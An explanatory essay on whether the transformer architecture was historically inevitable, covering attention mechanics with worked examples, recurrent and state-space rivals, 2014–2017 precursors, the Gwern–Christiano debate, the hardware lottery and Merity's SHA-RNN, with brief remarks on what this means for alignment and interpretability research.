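# How contingent the transformer was, and how alignment would look without it

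## The transformer, its rivals and what contingency means here

The transformer is the neural network design behind almost every leading AI model. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, and within a few years others had applied it to writing, programming, images and the structure of proteins. Its central operation, attention, gives each position in a text a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. Most earlier networks for language processed a text one word after another.

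Whether researchers would have arrived at the transformer anyway, or at something close to it, is partly a historical question. It also matters to AI safety, because researchers have used transformers to develop most of their techniques for steering and understanding language models. Some of those techniques may depend on attention, while others may depend on how developers train the models, or on the human writing they train them with, and would carry over to a different design.

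Those techniques come from two overlapping fields, alignment and interpretability. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including in situations that training did not cover. Much of their work concerns training. People or other models rate a model's answers, and further training shifts the model towards answers that rate well. Other work concerns oversight, such as checking the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Interpretability researchers study the inside of a trained model, which consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. They try to find out which patterns in its internal activity correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a person's name, and which components together carry out a step of computation. A dependable way of doing this would help alignment researchers check whether training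 had produced what they wanted.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model receives a huge quantity of human-written text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of a whole text:

p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

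Training adjusts the network to lower the sum of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 0.25 adds −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, to the sum, while one given 0.9 adds only about 0.11. To write, the model picks a token according to its predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and predicts again. Models that write this way, with each token conditioned on all the earlier ones, are called autoregressive.

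The formula for next-token prediction does not include attention. Recurrent networks learned this task before 2017, and a transformer can learn a different one. The architecture, training objective and training data are separate choices, but nearly all the well-known models have combined them in the same way, so it is easy to credit the architecture with something that the objective or the data produced.

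### Recurrence, convolution and attention

Any network that predicts the next token needs some way of bringing information from earlier positions to the current one. A recurrent network does this with a state, a list of numbers of fixed length that it updates at every token. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, was the standard kind before the transformer. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, give its update as follows:

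c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The cell state c_t is the memory after token t, and c̃_t is the candidate for what to add to it. The forget gate f_t, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory is kept, and the input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate is added. If an entry of the memory is 2.0, with a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of −1, the new entry is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.3. The output gate o_t controls how much of the memory the rest of the network receives as h_t. The network computes the candidate and all the gates from the current token and h_{t−1}, the output of the previous step. This dependence on the previous step lets an LSTM treat the same word differently according to what came before, but it also makes LSTMs slow to train.

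A convolutional network has no running state. Each layer applies one small set of weights to every window of k neighbouring positions, so with k = 3 a position receives information from itself and two others. Information from further away has to pass through multiple layers. Connecting the two ends of a thousand-token text takes hundreds of layers with ordinary windows, or about seven if the gaps between the positions in a window widen from layer to layer. The weights are also the same whatever the words are.

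Attention connects any two positions directly. For every position the network computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the position's current representation by three learned matrices. The dot product of one position's query with another's key is a score for how relevant the second position is to the first. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values with those weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, stack the vectors for all positions into matrices Q, K and V and write the whole operation in one line:

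Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores push softmax towards all-or-nothing weights, which make the network learn very slowly. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range.

Take the three tokens "Mary", "said" and "she", with d = 2 and some invented vectors:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
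|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (10, 0) |
| said | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 10) |
| she | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (5, 5) |

The dot products of the query for "she" with the three keys are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by √2 gives 2.83, 0 and 1.41. Softmax takes the exponential of each, which gives 16.92, 1 and 4.11, and divides by their sum, 22.03. The weights are therefore 0.768 on "Mary", 0.045 on "said" and 0.187 on "she" itself, and the output is

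0.768 × (10, 0) + 0.045 × (0, 10) + 0.187 × (5, 5) ≈ (8.6, 1.4)

Most of what the network now holds at "she" came from "Mary". In a real model, training sets the matrices that produce these vectors.

A model learning to predict the next token must not use later tokens, so a mask sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. "Mary" can then use only itself, and its output is (10, 0). "Said" has scores of 0 and 1.41, weights of 0.196 and 0.804, and an output of about (2.0, 8.0). None of the three calculations uses the result of another.

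A transformer layer runs several such operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight per layer. A small network then processes each position separately. The attention formula does not include word order, so the transformer also adds a code for each position to its input.

### Training one step at a time, or all at once

As the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a recurrent network must compute hidden state h₁ before h₂, and h₂ before h₃, and the backward calculation that adjusts the weights runs through the same chain in reverse. A text of a thousand tokens therefore takes a thousand consecutive steps, however many processors are available. Developers can train on many texts at once, but as Vaswani and colleagues pointed out, memory limits how many when the texts are long.

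With a transformer there is no chain along the text. During training the full text is already known, so the network can compute the queries, keys, values and outputs for every position together. Only the layers have to follow one another. Vaswani and colleagues compared the layer types for a text of n tokens, vectors of d entries and windows of width k, leaving out constant factors:

| Layer | Arithmetic | Consecutive steps | Longest path between two positions |
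|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² × d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k × n × d² | constant | log_k n, with widening gaps |

On long texts, an attention layer does more arithmetic than a recurrent one, roughly eight times as much with 4,096 tokens and vectors of 512 entries. But it takes a fixed number of sequential steps, while the recurrent layer needs 4,096, so more of its work can run in parallel. This suits a graphics processing unit (GPU), which contains thousands of small arithmetic units that run at the same time and is most efficient when multiplying large matrices. Google designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) around the same operation. QKᵀ is a large matrix multiplication, and Vaswani and colleagues preferred the dot product to another way of scoring relevance partly because fast code for it already existed. Their larger model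 trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. On English-to-German translation, it beat the best earlier result, which came from a combination of several convolutional models, with less than a third of the training computation.

Feng and colleagues measured how much the chain slows training. They removed h_{t−1} from the gates of an LSTM, along with a few other parts, so that a GPU could process all positions together. One training step became 235 times faster on texts of 512 tokens and 1,361 times faster on texts of 4,096. They wrote both versions in plain code, but LSTMs usually run on heavily optimised routines, so these ratios exaggerate the practical difference. The gap would still widen with the length of the text in optimised code, because it results from the structure of the computation.

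The advantage applies to training. During generation, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a transformer must produce text one token at a time, as an LSTM does. The LSTM needs fewer computing resources here, because its state stays the same size while the transformer's store of keys and values grows with the text.

Mathematically, an LSTM doesn't have to train step by step either. In Apple's *ParaRNN* paper, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) treat the updates for a text of L tokens as L simultaneous equations. Their method guesses all the states at once, then corrects the guesses by Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations by repeated approximation. In general the corrections might need as many as L rounds, which would save no time, but three were enough for the networks in the paper. Their adapted LSTMs, with up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers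 in a network), predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size. However, they had to simplify the connections inside the LSTM to keep the computation for the corrections manageable, and the result came eight years after the transformer.

### The rivals

**State-space models** are recurrent networks whose update is linear in the state: h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t. Two consecutive linear updates equal a single update of the same form, so a GPU can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and process 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. The best known is *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), which made the update depend on the current token so that the network can keep or discard information according to its content.

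**Linear attention** replaces the exponential in softmax with a simpler function applied separately to the query and the key. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Transformers are RNNs* that the contributions of all earlier tokens then add up to a running total of fixed size, and the network can train in parallel like a transformer and generate text like a recurrent network. DeltaNet and its descendants are variants with better rules for overwriting old entries in that total.

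**Hybrid models** mix layers of ordinary attention with state-space or linear-attention layers. The aim, according to the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), is to keep attention's precise retrieval of earlier details while using fewer computing resources on long texts. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) documents several recent hybrids in which one layer in every four uses ordinary attention. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, comes close to that ratio. It has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 with full attention, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from SGLang, which makes software for running such models.

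**Diffusion language models** start from a block of masked or random tokens and refine many of them at once over several steps. Google's DiffusionGemma, announced in *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), works on 256 tokens at a time and writes up to four times faster than a comparable autoregressive model, but at lower quality.

Unlike the other rivals, diffusion models change the training objective. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer, without the mask that prevents looking ahead, to fill in masked tokens. At 8 billion parameters, it was competitive with Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes DiffusionGemma as a fine-tuned version of the autoregressive Gemma 4.

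Changing a model's training objective can alter its behaviour a good deal even when the architecture stays almost the same. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained two small transformers on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories, one to predict the next token and the other, a diffusion model, to fill in masked tokens. Of a thousand stories from the next-token model, 99.8% began with "Once" and only 3.3% had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories. The diffusion model also made more grammatical mistakes. However, it was about a third larger, and Vicentino generated its stories with different settings, including a penalty on repetition, so the objective probably does not account for the whole difference.

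### What it means to call the transformer contingent

An outcome is contingent if it would have been different had some earlier event gone another way. A claim that something was contingent is vague until we specify what to remove from history, what to leave in place and how long to wait for a replacement. For example, "Without the 2017 paper, OpenAI could not have built GPT-3 by 2020" and "somebody would have invented the transformer by 2025" could both be true, even though they seem to conflict. For the transformer, it makes sense to leave in place the chips and text of the late 2010s, since any rival would have had to work with them.

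Removing an invention from history can then have one of three results. The first is a delay, after which other people make much the same invention. A substitute may instead take over its role, so that the field reaches models of similar abilities by a different technical route. Or AI may take a different path, towards systems that learn from something else or are good at other things. The boundary between a substitute and a different path depends partly on who is judging. A developer would treat two architectures with equal benchmark scores as substitutes, but an interpretability researcher whose tools trace attention weights would have to start again.

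People who call the transformer contingent or inevitable can also mean quite different things by "the transformer". The narrowest is **the 2017 paper**, *Attention Is All You Need*. *Attention Is All You Need* credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrence with self-attention, and Noam Shazeer with proposing the scaled dot product and the use of several heads. If the team had worked on something else that year, the natural first guess is that the transformer would have arrived later. Attention already existed, usually as an addition to a recurrent network, and the builders of convolutional translation systems were already trying to get rid of sequential computation. The online essay *You Could've Invented Transformers* reconstructs the design as a series of small repairs to simpler models, each prompted by a visible fault in the last, which makes the transformer look almost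 obvious. But the essay attributes the actual discovery to "a huge amount of trial-and-error" and singles out the step to queries, keys and values as the hardest to motivate. Its reconstruction is evidence that the transformer was reachable from what people knew, but not of how soon anyone would have reached it. If the paper's absence meant only a delay, alignment researchers would have ended up studying the same kind of model, but later.

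A larger claim is that large models could have been built without **attention as the main way of moving information**. That depends mostly on whether a substitute was available, and recent experiments give some reason to think one was. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a purely recurrent model built on Gated DeltaNet did at least as well as a transformer at every size tested, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Those models are small by current standards, though, and they come from a field with years of experience in training transformers. Mamba, too, borrows part of its basic block from the transformer. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a hybrid that outperforms full attention, but the hybrid still contains some attention layers, so it is weak evidence about a world without any. However, the main ingredient of a recurrent substitute is old. Feng and colleagues trace the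 parallel training of simplified recurrent networks to papers from 2017 and 2018, and the algorithm behind it to 1990. Nobody can observe whether anyone would have spent heavily on scaling up such networks without the transformer's example.

A broad enough definition of attention would make it inevitable, because it would include every successful rival. Linear attention, for example, is both attention and a recurrent network, which is why Katharopoulos and colleagues could call transformers recurrent networks. A more useful distinction is whether the model keeps a separate record of every earlier token or compresses the past into a state of fixed size. In Gu and Dao's phrase, attention "explicitly does not compress context at all". Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024) show in *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* that ordinary softmax attention can be written as a recurrence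 with a running total only if the state is infinitely large. By this standard, a world that ran entirely on linear attention would count as one with a substitute for the transformer, and the limits of fixed-size memory would matter there.

The broadest claim is about **large text-trained sequence models of any kind**. Testing it means imagining AI without the practice of training one big network on an enormous body of human writing and then adapting it to many tasks. Nie and colleagues argue that the abilities of language models come from learning the distribution of text in general, and do not depend on predicting it from left to right. Their results support that, but their model is a transformer, and the text, the chips and the interest in large models already existed when they built it. The architecture may still have mattered indirectly. If every available network had been as slow to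 train as an LSTM, developers might have decided that scale was not worth the money and spent it instead on systems that learn by trial and error in games and simulations. That would have been a fundamentally different path, because such systems need not have learned from human writing or worked in words at all, and researchers would have had to find other ways to tell the systems what to do and to check what they were doing.

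## The case that something like the transformer was coming anyway

In the three years before the transformer appeared, researchers in Montreal, New York, Edinburgh and elsewhere published most of its parts separately. People who think something like it was coming anyway cite this record, and argue that so many groups were trying to fix the same faults in recurrent networks that one of them would soon have put the parts together.

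### The parts and their dates

The oldest design related to the transformer dates from the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber, later a co-inventor of the LSTM, designed networks with "fast weights". In this design, one network changes the weights of another as input arrives. For each input, the first network produces two lists of numbers, multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and adds the grid of products to the second network's weights, which therefore act as a short-term memory. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that this method is formally equivalent to linear attention, with the two lists as key and value.

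Attention in its modern form came out of machine translation in September 2014. In the neural translators of the time, one recurrent network compressed the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and a second wrote the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. They kept both networks recurrent but had the first produce a separate vector for every source word. Before each word of the translation, a small network scored these vectors for relevance, and the second network received their average, weighted by those scores. On English-to-French translation, the score rose from 17.8 to 26.8 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches human ones. The older design did much worse on long sentences, but the new one showed no decline even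 at 50 words or more.

Six months later, *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) did away with the step-by-step reading. The network stored each sentence of a short story as two vectors, one for matching and one for content. It compared a question with all the matching vectors by dot product, and softmax turned the scores into weights for averaging the content vectors. It could then add the result to the question and repeat the lookup. The error rate on questions that depend on two facts from the story fell from 62% with one lookup to 16% with two. The network also roughly matched LSTMs at predicting the next word in ordinary text. However, lookups ran only from the question to the stored sentences, which did not exchange information with one another.

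In January 2016, Cheng, Dong and Lapata's *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* let the words of a single text attend to each other by giving an LSTM a separate memory slot for every earlier word. On a standard test, this lowered the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between) from 115 to 108. Each step still needed the result of the previous one.

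*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, June 2016) removed recurrence altogether, though for a smaller task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model, built at Google, matched the 86.3% accuracy of Cheng and colleagues' LSTM with about a ninth of the parameters, and reached 86.8% once the words within each sentence could attend to each other. Because it only chose between three labels, it didn't show whether attention alone was enough to write text. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, March 2017) placed several sets of attention weights side by side on top of an LSTM and penalized overlap between them, so that each would pick out a different aspect of the sentence. The transformer's attention heads do a similar job.

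Facebook's researchers were meanwhile replacing recurrence with convolution. *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) did this in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and gave the same reasons that Vaswani and colleagues later gave for self-attention: more parallel computation and shorter paths between distant words. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring et al., 2017) came out in May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, and replaced recurrence in the decoder, which writes the translation, as well. Its model trained on all positions at once, used position codes, and had dot-product attention to the source sentence in every decoder layer. It beat Google's LSTM translator by 0.5 BLEU on English-to-German and 1.6 on English-to-French.

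### What was still missing in early 2017

By May 2017 each main property of the transformer had appeared somewhere, but no system had all of them:

| System | Every word attends to others in its text | Stacked attention layers | Several heads | Parallel training | Can write text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator with attention, September 2014 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Memory network, March 2015 | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
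| LSTM with internal attention, January 2016 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Google's sentence-pair classifier, June 2016 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Sentence embedding, March 2017 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Facebook's convolutional translator, May 2017 | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Transformer, June 2017 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

On paper, the last step looks small, because replacing the convolutions in Facebook's translator with self-attention would give something close to a transformer. *Sockeye* (December 2017), which describes a translation toolkit, even writes the convolutional model's attention in terms of queries, keys and values, with a single head, although the transformer paper had already made that notation familiar.

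The improvement in translation quality was moderate as well, and the reduction in training computation was a bigger advance. According to Vaswani and colleagues, the smaller transformer scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German against 25.2 for Facebook's model, with about a third of the computation. On English-to-French, only the larger transformer beat Facebook's model, scoring 41.8 against 40.5 with less than a sixth of the computation.

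However, counting components makes the step look easier than it was. The blogger akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, credits the 2017 paper with a particular combination that also included normalisation, a training recipe and matrix shapes that suited the hardware. Finding that combination took a lot of experimentation. The paper's contribution note credits Niki Parmar with evaluating "countless model variants". In NVIDIA's write-up of a panel it hosted in 2024 with seven of the authors, Llion Jones recalled that the team had begun removing pieces of the model to see how much worse it would perform, and was surprised when the results improved. If the team did not expect attention to work without the other pieces, there is little reason to think their competitors did.

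The groups were also less independent than they look from a list of dates. Parikh and colleagues took the idea of attention within a sentence from Cheng and colleagues, and *Structured Attention Networks* (2017) built on the Parikh model. One of Parikh's co-authors, Jakob Uszkoreit, went on to propose the transformer's central idea, so without the transformer team, some of the earlier progress would not have happened either. But people in the field read and extended each other's work within months, so continued progress didn't depend on any one team.

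### Obvious in hindsight

Precursors are easy to pick out once we know what they led to. Someone reading the same literature in 2016 could have predicted larger LSTMs with attention, better memory networks or translation by convolution, all of which serious researchers were working on.

*You Could've Invented Transformers*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, also works backwards from the finished design. His route starts with counts of short word sequences and moves to learned word vectors, then to convolutions over a sliding window, then to networks that mix information across a whole text with fixed weights. Letting those weights depend on the words leads to attention. Gwern presents this as an imaginary history for teaching, and says that following the real one is "neither possible nor enlightening". Two of his steps did not exist in 2017, when the transformer was published. Dynamic convolutions,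 which adapt their weights to the input, appeared in 2019, and MLP-Mixer, his example of mixing with fixed weights, appeared in 2021. The actual inventors reached the transformer by adding attention to recurrent networks and then finding that they could remove the recurrence.

The dates of the transformer's precursors suggest roughly how long the discovery would have taken without the 2017 team. Between September 2014 and May 2017, a notable step came about every five months. At that pace, a delay of one or two years seems more likely than ten, though this extrapolates from a handful of papers that we now know were on the right track.

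### What simultaneous invention predicts

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. The Technium, a technology blog, quotes some of their cases, including four astronomers in four countries who discovered sunspots in 1611 and four people who formulated the conservation of energy in 1847. Brian Potter, in an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily, adds more recent cases, including the jet engine and the integrated circuit. According to AcaWiki's summary, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is, but that nobody can know it in advance.

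Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961, arguing that even discoveries made by one person would usually have been made by others if they hadn't stopped working on the problem when somebody published.

The theory predicts that other teams were close to the transformer in 2017 and that one of them would have published something similar before long, but it doesn't predict the details. Edison, Swan and Maxim, for example, each built a different electric light bulb. A Facebook version of the transformer might have kept some convolutions or had no separate attention heads, which would matter to interpretability researchers who study heads one at a time.

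Parts of the transformer certainly had multiple inventors. Sukhbaatar and colleagues describe three systems from 2014 that combined stored vectors with some notion of attention, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that another group proposed the same form of self-attention at the same time, for answering questions. The complete design has no known independent duplicate. The nearest candidate is a network for representing sentences without recurrence or convolution, published in September 2017 by Shen, Zhou and colleagues. *DiSAN* (2017) discusses the transformer at length, however, so it doesn't count as a separate discovery. Merton would have expected this, since anyone close to the same idea in June 2017 could read the transformer paper as soon as it went online. His theory is hard to test here because its supporters can explain a duplicate and the lack of one equally well.

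The list of 148 cases has a related weakness. Ogburn and Thomas collected inventions that had several inventors, so their list can't show how many other inventions would have waited decades for a second inventor. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay, favours inevitability and mentions 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, but it concedes that convincing proof would require rerunning history.

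Fast weights are an awkward case for the theory, because Schmidhuber had the core of linear attention in the early 1990s, about 25 years before the transformer. A defender can reply that the chips of the time were far too slow and there was little digital text to train on. That is plausible for most of the period, and it fits the burst of activity after 2014. If so, knowing the idea was nowhere near enough, and the forecast of a short delay depends on the hardware and data of the late 2010s.

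Chance could still have affected when the transformer arrived. The Financial Times account, *Transformers: the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*, describes how a chance conversation led to the months of collaboration that produced the paper. Without that conversation, the paper might have come later or from other people, as Ogburn and Thomas would have readily accepted.

### Which world without attention?

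During a 2021 online debate about whether AI progress comes in sudden jumps, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano responded to Gwern's prediction that language models would have plateaued without the transformer. He argued that nobody can infer this from the performance of the recurrent networks people actually built, because the answer depends on what other researchers would have tried instead and how well that would have worked.

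Christiano also asked what Gwern meant to remove from history, since attention combined with LSTMs was already popular by the time of the transformer. If attention had never caught on after 2014, machine translation researchers would have had to ignore a method that improved their scores by nine points. If they had used it widely between two texts but nobody had thought of using it within one, at least three groups would have had to miss an idea they worked on in 2016 and early 2017. Christiano allowed that Gwern could be right about the consequences in some of these worlds, but he thought there was less to learn from an implausible world.

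Christiano's argument works well against a history with no self-attention at all, but it doesn't rule out a milder version in which researchers keep adding self-attention to LSTMs until, say, 2020, because nobody tries removing the LSTM. The surprise that Jones described makes this version fairly believable. Whether the three-year delay would have mattered depends on how companies spent their money in the meantime.

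### Whether another architecture would have done

Christiano also thought the gain from LSTMs to transformers was too modest to count as a sudden jump. Some people hold the more general view that, with enough data and computation, one reasonable architecture does about as well as another. If they are right, it matters less whether anyone else would have found the transformer.

The 2017 results offer some support. The larger transformer beat Google's earlier LSTM system by 3.8 BLEU on English-to-German, with 4.5 million sentence pairs, but by only 1.9 on English-to-French, with 36 million. However, the LSTM system had used about six times as much training computation as the transformer on the French task, and the same amount on the German one. The extra computation may explain the narrower gap, in which case the LSTM could substitute for the transformer, but only by using much more computation.

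Researchers were also developing recurrent networks that trained faster than an LSTM. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman (2025) describe Mamba as essentially an LSTM reduced to its memory cell, with gates that no longer depend on the previous state. They point out that several groups proposed similar networks between 2016 and 2020, including the Quasi-RNN and the Simple Recurrent Unit. In May 2017, Gehring and colleagues noted that the Quasi-RNN had not yet improved on the best results on large benchmarks. Recurrent networks of this general kind have since matched transformers at up to a billion parameters.

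Noam Shazeer, another of the 2017 authors, seems to hold a version of the substitution view. On the 2024 panel he compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion. "We could have done the industrial revolution on the steam engine," he said, "but it would just have been a pain." He was talking about whether the field could have managed without the transformer. In NVIDIA's account, none of the seven authors on the panel estimated how soon someone else would have invented it.

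## The case that history could have gone otherwise

Some people believe that AI would look very different today if nobody had invented the transformer, because no other network of the time could have made good use of so much computing power. Others believe that suitable networks existed or could have been developed, and that researchers neglected them because the transformer suited the chips and software they already had. Both groups think history could have gone otherwise, but if somebody had spent heavily on recurrent networks in 2018, the first group would expect those networks to have stalled, while the second would expect them to have caught up with the transformer.

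### A plateau without the transformer

Gwern Branwen argued in the 2021 debate that there was no substitute for the transformer. He noted that hardly anyone had trained an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) with more than 100 million parameters, and that published measurements suggested larger ones gained little from their extra size. He also considered the transformer a separate family of networks that nobody would have reached by making small improvements to an LSTM.

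Gwern then imagined what OpenAI would have done. In reality, the company released GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, in 2020, and other companies hurried to build similar models. In Gwern's story, OpenAI spends $10 million on a recurrent version, which may not even match the much smaller GPT-2, and gives up. Google, Facebook and the Asian laboratories have no success to copy, and language models stop growing. Gwern compared this to aviation, where forecasters in the 1950s assumed speeds would keep rising and expected hypersonic personal aircraft. He added that the longer the transformer took to arrive, the more unused computing power would have been available for it, so progress might have resumed with a jump.

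His evidence that nothing else would have filled the gap was that, by 2021, no recurrent network had appeared that kept improving with size. But the work that would produce one had already begun. Danieli and colleagues trace the state-space models that led to Mamba in 2023 back to a 2020 paper, and describe Mamba as a potential alternative to the transformer, at least for small and medium-sized models. Their own adapted LSTMs kept pace with transformers at 7 billion parameters, seventy times the size at which Gwern thought LSTMs stopped improving. Making this practical took custom GPU code, which ran the networks up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step program. But the underlying technique combines Newton's method, which is centuries old, with a parallel algorithm from the 1980s.

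These networks don't settle what would have happened without the transformer, because their designers had its example to follow. Gwern made the same point about a group of networks with neither attention nor recurrence, which researchers found by seeing how much of a transformer they could remove. But the lack of good recurrent networks before 2021 is weak evidence for his side too. It doesn't show that nobody could have made one, because researchers who had a working transformer had little reason to improve the LSTM. Christiano's reply, that the answer depends on what people would have tried instead, still holds.

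Gwern's claim about a separate family is also hard to reconcile with the transformer's origins, since LSTMs with attention were already popular and its inventors replaced the recurrence with more attention. Another participant in the debate recalled that Gwern himself once expected recurrent networks to hold up with minor changes that removed obstacles to scaling. That is a fair description of a state-space model. Mamba did not appear until 2023, even though the benefits of scale were already clear from transformers, so a plateau of several years is believable, but one lasting decades is much harder to believe.

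### The hardware lottery

The idea that good alternatives can lose for lack of suitable machines owes much to Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). The title refers to cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her earliest example is the analytical engine, a programmable computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. Babbage never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts that were precise enough, and engineers had to rediscover its principles a century later.

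Neural networks are her main example. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the necessary methods, including backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust each weight. But ordinary processors carry out instructions one after another and fetch data through a single channel to memory, which made large matrix multiplications very slow. Most of the special machines built for AI in the 1980s suited logic programming, the dominant approach of the time, and so did the most popular AI languages, LISP and Prolog. Neural networks took off only after researchers in the 2000s began running them on GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games and film graphics. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team managed the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

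Hooker worried that more specialised chips would make it even harder for unusual ideas to compete. She cited capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. A new generation of chips typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have paying users.

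The transformer benefited from suiting the chips of its day, but its designers knew what those chips were good at and built the network accordingly, which doesn't look much like winning a lottery. Buteau, in *Lessons from Llion Jones*, quotes Jones as saying that the team "literally designed the transformer to work as fast as possible" on the hardware available at the time. GPUs also existed decades before the transformer, and LSTMs ran on the same ones. Researchers had already had years to adapt LSTMs to them.

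Noam Shazeer described the LSTM's problem in *AI Transformed*, an interview in The Batch. When a chip multiplies a single vector by a weight matrix, it spends 99% of the time reading the matrix from memory. To be efficient, it has to apply the same weights to many vectors at once. A transformer in training can take those vectors from a single text, while an LSTM needs many texts at once, which uses memory that could have gone to a larger model.

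The same problem would arise on any chip that does arithmetic quickly but moves data slowly. Different hardware might have changed the ranking of architectures. Hooker mentions experimental chips that compute inside their own memory, which could remove much of the delay that Shazeer described. But nobody could buy such chips in quantity in 2017, so a rival that depended on them would have had to wait. Given the chips of the late 2010s, an architecture that suited them had a real advantage. The luck came earlier, when the video game market paid for the development of parallel chips. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

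### One LSTM on one GPU

A year before Hooker's essay, the independent researcher Stephen Merity tried to show that an older kind of network, the LSTM, could still compete. *Single Headed Attention RNN* (Merity, 2019) imagines a world in which "Attention Is All You Need" is a hit pop song and the transformer's inventors never publish their work. Merity doubts that progress would have stopped until somebody reconstructed the transformer, and expects that other lines of research would have flourished. He then pursued one such line himself by improving an LSTM on a single GPU in his apartment.

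His network, the SHA-RNN, has four LSTM layers, a feed-forward part similar to a transformer's, and one attention head near the top. Merity trained it on enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of an old copy of Wikipedia, to predict the text one character at a time. Researchers score this task in bits per character, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct character. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 corresponds to a typical p of one half.

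| Model | Parameters | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Merity's LSTM, no attention | 51 million | 1.330 |
| Mogrifier LSTM, no attention | 48 million | 1.146 |
| SHA-RNN, one attention head | 52 million | 1.076 |
| SHA-RNN, four attention heads | 54 million | 1.068 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 41 million | 1.06 |
| Transformer-XL, 18 layers | 88 million | 1.03 |
| Adaptive Transformer | 39 million | 1.02 |
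| Sparse Transformer | 95 million | 0.99 |

With one attention head, the SHA-RNN came very close to the smaller Transformer-XL. It typically gave the correct character a probability of about 0.474, against the Transformer-XL's 0.480. Each pass through the training data took half an hour. Putting a head on every layer raised that to 67 minutes and barely improved the score, which led Merity to ask whether the field had begun spending compute on complexity it did not need.

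Merity's results support a narrower claim than his alternative history. His own LSTM scored far worse without attention. He ran that version with settings from the version with four attention heads, so it could probably have done better, but even the best LSTM without attention in his comparison was well behind. A world that ran on SHA-RNNs would therefore still use attention, but less of it. The Adaptive Transformer also weakens his case, because it got a better score with fewer parameters and, as Merity acknowledged, could train on one GPU in a matter of hours. The SHA-RNN had about 50 million parameters, which is below the size at which Gwern expected LSTMs to stall, so its success is compatible with his prediction. *SHAQ* (2021), a follow-up, replaced the LSTM with a faster recurrent layer and improved both speed and accuracy, but on the same small dataset.

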